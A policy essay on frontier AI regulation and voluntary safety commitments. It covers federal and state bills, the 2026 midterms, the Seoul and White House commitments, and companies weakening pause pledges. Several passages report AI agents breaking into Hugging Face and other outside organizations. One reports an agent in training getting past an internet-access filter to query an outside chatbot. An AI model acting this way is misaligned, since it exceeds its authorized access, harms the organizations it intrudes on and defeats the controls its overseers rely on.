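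The pressure may have worked in Utah and failed in New York because Republicans run Utah and Democrats run New York. But Republican voters did not seem to mind Fiefia's defiance. In June he won a primary against a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%.

### Two objections in the Senate

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several senators tried to pass safety bills before the elections. Two of them asked for unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if even one senator objects. A failed request is therefore weak evidence of whether a majority would have voted for the bill.

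John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, was the first to try, with his AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September. It would have required anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch that the company itself would control. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

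On 29 September Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would require safety reviews. He had introduced the bill with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Senator Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, as reported in Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Warner had also proposed the Secure AI Act, which would give the government access to frontier models for testing but no power to stop their release, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains.

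Cruz's objection is weak evidence that he opposes every binding rule. Two weeks earlier, he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were among the backers of a different bill, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview with Warner. Warner thought that bill was well-intentioned but too focused on reporting incidents after they had happened. Bipartisan talks on AI safety had also stalled by the day of the objection, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The senators disagreed about what to require as well as whether to act.

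Other Republicans gave reasons unrelated to China. In the same Reuters report, Representative Ralph Norman said, "I'm for limited government", and Representative Roger Williams wanted to start by letting the private sector compete and grow. Reuters linked the party's hesitation to the investment and stock market gains from AI, but that is the reporters' interpretation, and neither man said it.

Ideology can't fully explain the hesitation, because many of the same politicians have voted for a binding rule on AI. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. The House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. The harm was obvious, the remedy was simple, and the law didn't require anyone to slow the training of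 a model.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal for frontier developers is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte said the bill would help the United States remain "the global leader in AI", according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Politicians can therefore use American leadership as an argument for a binding rule as well as against one.

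The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of duties, and a company in a higher tier must also meet the duties of any lower tier.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the government; hire an independent auditor every year |
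| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion | Retain a verifier, licensed by the government, that reports at least every six months |

The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells very little, which California's revenue threshold could miss. The government could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

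The bill would require more of developers than SB 53 does. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by writing an unambitious one. Auditors would check whether a large developer had followed its framework, and the licensed verifiers would judge whether the safeguards of the largest developers were good enough. The verifiers' standard is loose, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects enormous benefits could therefore defend a considerable risk. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

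Most of these duties are paperwork and outside checks, which barely slow training. But the Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if he found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 more, with renewal only on a new finding. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison. If the first two orders ran their full length, they would stop work on a model for about four and a half months. That is a large part of a seven-month lead, but the order would apply to one developer, and its American competitors could continue.

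Under the preemption in Section 9 of the July bill, states could not place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI, and their protections for children. But Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds or owns a model, and the bill's own duties start at 10^26 operations. A state therefore could not require a smaller developer to disclose catastrophic risks, even though the federal law would not require it either.

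An earlier draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws on model development for three years. Trahan's office argued that standards for transparency and auditing "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that the draft turned the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. A letter against the three-year preemption was signed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that parts of the industry objected to the draft's audits and data-sharing. The July bill kept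 the audits and set no end date for its preemption.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would override state laws that protect the public less than the federal act but keep stronger ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and the full text was not yet public.

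A floor removes the main benefit that technology companies hoped for from a federal law. Matt Schruers, the head of the CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether there was "a harmonized national approach or not", Keith reported. Under a floor, a developer could face both a federal framework and a stricter one in California. Somebody would also have to decide whether a state law was "more protective" if, for example, it required faster incident reports but weaker audits.

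### The midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, from January they will hold at least 259 House seats to 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They also took six governorships from Republicans, for a total of 30, and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. State attorneys general can already sue over misleading safety claims, and under the FRONTIER Act they could choose to receive incident reports and help enforce the law.

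The result changes who decides which bills reach a committee or a vote, but Democrats cannot legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so the party would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so it would need 11 Republican senators and, on the count above, about 31 Republican representatives. In Executive Order 14409, the White House has ruled out compulsory licences for new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

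Democrats disagree about how much to restrict AI development. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to begin with a pause on advanced AI, and a House bill she helped introduce would halt the training of any system above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. Trahan's bill contains no general pause. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a special committee on AI, but the incoming heads of existing committees have shown little enthusiasm for the idea. Cruz opposed it too, though he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

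Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) note in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that more than half of the voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. The question covered both subjects at once, so some of these voters may have been thinking of electricity bills or building sites rather than the control of frontier models.

Congress failed to pass safety rules under Democratic leadership as well. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings on AI with technology executives and other guests, which led to a report that emphasized funding. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and personal data had little to do with a race to the frontier and had support in both parties, but none became law. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, while Hickok and Rotenberg think the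 secrecy of the meetings also contributed.

### Europe's delay and Britain's missing bill

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 although it was further behind the leading American developers than China was. Dependence on investment explains this decision fairly well, because most of the companies that must obey the Act's rules for the most capable models are American, and Europe had less of its own industry to protect. Objections within Europe support the same explanation. In November 2023 France, the home of Mistral AI, joined Germany and Italy in asking for codes of conduct instead of legal duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

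The EU then delayed parts of the Act. Duties for "high-risk" systems were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products like medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and said it wanted to lighten the burden on European business. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. Uncertainty, lobbying and the fear of falling behind economically were thus all reasons for delay.

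The postponement did not affect frontier developers' duties under Articles 53 and 55. The Omnibus also added prohibitions on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. As in Washington, legislators found it easier to act against a clear harm than to agree on general standards.

Britain has not legislated for frontier developers. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and the party has been in government since July of that year. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed a bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration and partly because they feared making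 the country less attractive to AI companies. On that account, Britain is worried about losing American investment and has little concern about a Chinese lead.

### How much fear of a rival explains

In December 2025, the month of the order against state laws, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. This decision is the hardest to reconcile with a race against China, because a shortage of computing power is the main thing keeping Chinese developers behind. A government that feared losing its lead would guard that advantage before it worried about incident reports. The decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, according to Lau and colleagues. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers.

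The strategic argument for such sales is that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments, and in November the department moved against Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad. Even so, the administration accepted a much larger risk to the American lead when a company stood to profit than the one it rejected when a state wanted safety plans. Commercial influence explains the two decisions together better than fear of China does.

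California, New York and Illinois legislated under the same foreign competition that federal officials cited against legislating, so such competition does not by itself prevent a binding rule. But this is weaker evidence than it first appears, because governors are not responsible for the country's defence. If a state law did damage the American position, the whole country would bear the loss, and Congress could still override the law. A federal official might sincerely give China more weight than a governor does. The states also passed only light laws, so their example does not show whether a government that feared a rival would accept a strict one.

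Dependence on investment poorly explains what the states have done. California relies on AI companies more than any other state, yet it was the first to impose binding rules on frontier developers. The same reliance may have helped to keep its law mild.

Every strict bill that has come close to passing in the United States has either failed or lost its strictest parts, as SB 1047 and the RAISE Act did. Fear of a rival, lobbying and uncertainty could each explain this pattern. The effect of campaign money is just as hard to isolate. Leading the Future, a fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict state rules, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in early 2026. Money may have changed some votes, but the industry's lobbying doesn't reliably succeed. The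 industry failed to get the moratorium it wanted through the Senate or the veto it wanted in Connecticut, and Trahan moved towards the critics of preemption after they campaigned against her draft.

Federal opposition to light rules is more revealing, because such rules would slow companies too little to explain it. The letter against HB 286 and the order against state laws are consistent with a dispute over who regulates the industry and with the companies' wish for a single set of rules. Fear of China probably explains some of the resistance to strict federal limits, which would slow companies more. Trahan's revised bill separates the two motives better than earlier proposals did, because it would set a federal floor made up mostly of reports and audits. An official concerned mainly about China has little reason to reject that floor, while one who mainly wants to stop the states from regulating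 has a strong reason to.

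## How AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Because Washington is reluctant to bind AI companies, the United States depends on their promises. The most detailed study of how well they keep such promises covers the commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

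### Eight promises, 30 questions

The White House text is three pages long, mixes specific actions with general aims, and does not define how much a company must do to meet a commitment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the text.

| Commitment | Indicators | Example |
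|---|---|---|
| Attack one's own models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 3 | Do the tests cover every risk the White House named? |
| Share information about risks | 4 | Does the company share it with governments? |
| Protect model weights | 3 | Does it have a programme to detect insider threats? |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 2 | Does it offer rewards or contests for finding them? |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | Can people check whether its tools made an image? |
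| Report publicly on models | 7 | Does it report their limitations? |
| Research risks to society | 4 | Does it take steps to protect children? |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | Does it help citizens understand the technology? |

Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting, which has more indicators, counts more than twice as much as protecting model weights.

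The average score was 52%. The paper's summary puts OpenAI first with 83%, but its detailed results give Anthropic and Microsoft the same score, 25 points out of 30. Google had 80%, Meta and Amazon 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the promise that matters most to a country's lead in AI, with an average score of 17%. Eleven scored zero, none earned all three points, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. The companies averaged 34% on outside reporting of flaws, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) test their models.

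### What the scores leave open

A company that keeps a promise without saying so scores zero, even though only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A developer may guard its weights well and have good reason not to describe how, and there is some evidence that such secrecy lowered the score for weight security. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and six replied. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, the magazine found some progress on cybersecurity and insider threats, though it relied largely on the companies' own accounts.

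Secrecy is much less likely to explain the 34% on outside reporting, because a reward for finding flaws works only if outsiders know about it. Some companies also claimed credit that the scorers refused. For example, Salesforce pointed to its existing reward programme but didn't say the programme covered its AI systems.

The method can also make companies look better than they are. They scored highest, 92%, on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many earned the points automatically because they don't make models that produce either. The seven that do averaged 84%. Where the wording was vague, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 52% therefore measures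 documented effort, and companies may have kept a larger or smaller share of their promises.

Companies may have kept some commitments by doing what they would have done anyway. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which it also does to advertise them. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 42.5% for those that signed two months later. Since both groups had at least 15 months to act, the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. They did not score the same companies before 2023, or similar companies that never signed, so their results cannot show the effect of signing.

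Some promises are hard for outsiders to check. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to tell each other about threats, flaws and dangerous abilities in their models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the forum announced in February 2026 that they had done so, but did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident it concerned. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI.

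It was also unclear how long the 2023 promises would last. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the commitments they had made to Biden. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are easier to check. Sixteen companies accepted them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies agreed to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

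METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists 12 companies with published frameworks in the later version of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six signatories had published nothing: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight of the 20 signatories as having broken this promise, including all three Chinese companies.

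Some of the 12 companies were late. An earlier version of METR's list has only a draft from xAI and nothing from Nvidia, and xAI's finished framework is dated August 2025, six months after the summit in France. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. The deadline may therefore have prompted some companies to publish sooner, even though nobody could punish them for missing it.

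The newest evidence is from the Future of Life Institute, which collected material up to 3 June 2026. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish one. Publishing a framework was the easiest of the Seoul promises to verify, yet two years later the companies that had not kept it had faced no formal consequences.

Besides publishing a framework, the companies promised in Seoul to set conditions for halting both the development and the deployment of a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six did both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. By this count, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had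 turned the central promise into company policy.

It's hard to tell whether companies follow even the frameworks they have published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the paper suggests might be natural in such a young field. But it also found the commitments so vague that a reader could not easily predict what a company would do or determine afterwards whether it had kept its word.

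A dispute over a Google safety report shows the same problem. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety information until weeks later. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was keeping them. The signatories had promised to be transparent about how they carried out the commitments, but had not promised to publish a report on the day of release. California's SB 53 now requires the companies it covers to publish a report when they release a new model.

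### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are four of the six companies whose frameworks covered both kinds of halt. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that all four had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of them had made the pledge depend on what competitors did.

Anthropic has made the clearest change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the earliest of these frameworks. METR quotes two terms from version 2.2, which applied until February 2026. A "Capability Threshold" marked the point at which the company had to upgrade its protections, and "Required Safeguards" were the standard those protections had to meet. If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company was supposed to hold it back and, if necessary,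 stop training. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, it presents a possible pause as one of several recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic explicitly does not commit to following them on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also introduced regular risk reports and a public roadmap for safety work, and the institute says the company committed to outside audits.

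Version 2.2 required Anthropic to stop unless a rival's conduct had made stopping pointless, but under version 3.0 it continues by default, unless its lead is large enough to allow a halt.

Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 framework says the company does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and that a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework is looser, since the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework, which the company replaced in 2026, said "we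 will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

The companies justify these clauses by applying the race argument to firms instead of countries. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that promising restraint unilaterally made little sense while competitors pushed ahead, and that stopping would not help anyone.

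The institute's reviewers called the retreat a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the board. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. Its grades, which ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, therefore call for caution. The change in Anthropic's policy, however, is a matter of public record.

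The models of two competing states suggest that Kaplan's argument is reasonable for a full halt but much weaker for measures that slow development only a little, such as testing a model or guarding its weights. The argument therefore does not support a clause that lets a company reconsider its whole framework when rivals are careless, as Google DeepMind's appears to.

These clauses also leave the judgement to the company, which would profit from judging loosely. Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant, and OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. If every developer may relax its commitments when another does, the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for all of them.

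The companies say they would stop together. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind indicated this in January 2026, and in mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, each proposal would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither proposal defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

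### The pauses of 2026

Giving up revenue or training time for safety is better evidence that a company keeps its commitments than publishing a document. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up revenue or training time without waiting for their rivals to do the same.

OpenAI acted first, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026)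 that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external evaluations of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

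OpenAI began a second round of pauses in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter that restricted its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause other work in which its most capable models use tools, including training, until it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Days later, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

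These decisions are evidence that a developer will sometimes stop alone. OpenAI gave up weeks of training, and then a product launch, while Google, Meta and its Chinese competitors were free to continue. Its August pause on Astra also resembles what its framework prescribes for a model that may be critical, which is some evidence that the framework influenced the decision.

But nearly all the pauses followed an incident. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A safety framework is supposed to make a company act on such warnings before anyone is harmed. OpenAI came closest to this when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result, before the public could use the model, but this was after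 a summer of break-ins. By then OpenAI also had to think about lawsuits, regulators and customers, so concern for safety may not have been its only motive.

The August pauses were also short and partial, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again. In July, the Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's safety advisers. The institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' consent.

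### The June order on testing

The federal government responded to these dangers by asking for further voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to create a voluntary system in which it examines frontier models before companies release them to the public. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks he was probably reacting to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models.

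Such testing may not be entirely voluntary. The same month, according to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 days after its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's model Sol. A developer that has seen the government suspend a model has a strong reason to offer its next one for inspection. If most companies take part, that would be weak evidence that they keep promises when they face no threat of government action.

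To show that the system works, the government could publish when it received each new frontier model, how long it had to test it, and when the developer released it. The public would also need to know whether the developer fixed the problems that testers found. If officials received a model the day before its launch, it would count as tested, but they would have no time to influence the release.

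### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which models got into systems they were not supposed to reach (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Those three companies signed it along with Google, Nvidia and xAI, and it commits all six to four layers of control.

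1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and in use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the words that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
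3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

A company that ignores its commitments faces no penalty under the Accord. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that no federal agency supervises compliance, no government body certifies it, and the text neither names the auditors nor specifies what they must test. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but this may create legal problems. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

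Signatories and officials disagreed about how much the Accord had achieved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu.

The Accord corrects one of the faults that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. They criticized the White House for asking the same things of very different companies. For example, it asked companies that mostly don't develop models to protect model weights better. The Accord is aimed at companies that train and deploy frontier models. Wang and colleagues also recommended that commitments specify exactly what counts as completion and let the public verify it. The Accord doesn't specify this or provide for public verification. Its auditors and internal teams report to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish their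 findings.

On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on dates, according to a White House statement carried by the broadcaster CNA (2026). The table lists these dates alongside the evidence that would show whether a company had done more than the minimum.

| Layer | What the companies agreed | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | The standards themselves, including the test results that would stop a training run or a release |
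| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its size, whom it reports to, and whether it can halt work |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, its other business with the company, its access to unreleased models, and its findings |
| Board committee | "Aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Its members, the date of the meeting, and the problems it told managers to fix |

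The dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September, but a company can meet most of them with little effort. It has hired an auditor once it signs a contract, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything. Crowell & Moring observe that many developers already have internal safety teams, so the second layer may require nothing new of them. The wording is weakest for the committee, which is supposed to make sure managers act on the auditors' findings.

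The auditors' independence will matter more than when they start. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute began asking developers whether their outside evaluators have financial ties to them, play a role in their governance, or depend on them commercially. The signatories could publish the same information without revealing anything about their models. New California laws will create a process for validating AI auditors, which could give the companies a list to choose from.

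The best evidence would be an audit that finds a serious fault, followed by a delay while the company fixes it. If every audit reports no serious faults, outsiders cannot tell whether the controls are good or the audits were undemanding unless they can see what the auditors tested. Incidents offer a partial check, because a company whose agents break into another outside system after 31 January would have to explain whether its new controls missed the problem or caught it and were overruled.

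## When voluntary programmes work and when they fail

The White House Accord sets no penalty for breaking it, but a company that does may still lose customers, pay more for insurance or anger other companies whose reputations suffer with its own. Legislators may also conclude that promises are not enough. Economists have studied these pressures for decades in polluting industries, where they can measure whether companies that made a promise behaved differently from those that didn't.

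The chemical industry shows how much companies can depend on each other's conduct. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the whole industry's reputation because most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. In that situation, even a careful company gains if the others improve. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider unsafe.

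Concern for its reputation makes a company behave well only if outsiders can see what it does. King and Lenox warn that a common code can be a "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look like careful ones. After an accident, a member can also cite the code as proof that it was not negligent. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three dangers: careless companies join to hide their record, members sign up without doing the work, and others benefit from the industry's better reputation without helping to improve it. Customers are also a weak check on catastrophic risk from AI, because most of the people in danger are not customers of the company responsible.

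### What a threat of legislation is worth

A credible threat of regulation is a firm's belief that a binding rule is likely if its voluntary effort falls short. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models how such a threat affects a polluter negotiating with a regulator. In the simplest form of the result, a firm will voluntarily spend up to the probability of a rule multiplied by what the rule would cost it. If a rule would cost the firm 100, it will spend at most 30 to avoid the rule when the probability is 30%, and at most 5 when it is 5%.

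These figures are upper limits, and a firm that bargains well will agree to less. A regulator may accept 30 instead of holding out for 100 because the smaller effort is certain and saves the trouble of passing a law. The first precautions also tend to be the most useful, so a certain 30 may remove more danger than a 30% chance of 100. Segerson and Miceli found that with a single firm, there is always an agreement both sides prefer, and that the firm generally agrees to more effort when a law is more likely.

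A government that rules out legislation weakens the promises it asks for. The Trump administration has rejected compulsory licences for new models and fought state AI laws while asking companies to sign the Accord. If this opposition cut the chance of a binding rule from 30% to 5%, the most a company would do to avoid the rule would fall by five-sixths, even if its promise were worded the same. Companies still face some threat of binding rules, because states can legislate and Democrats will control Congress from January. Federal preemption would remove much of that threat if it put no federal duty in place of state laws.

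The race with China gives officials little reason to give up the threat of binding rules, because a law that hasn't passed slows companies only through the effort they make to avoid it. However, Segerson (1998) notes in *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* that a threat is credible only if the regulator is prepared to carry it out. Companies will soon stop believing an official who would never sign a binding rule.

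Some evidence suggests that companies respond to legal threats before anyone carries them out. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued the owners of 46 power plants under a rule that sets strict emission limits for older plants after major modifications. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, estimated how likely each plant was to be named in a lawsuit, based on its past emissions and investments. Where that likelihood was one standard deviation higher, emissions fell by about 10% on the eve of the lawsuits. These companies feared that the EPA would enforce an existing law, which is a more definite threat than a bill that may never pass.

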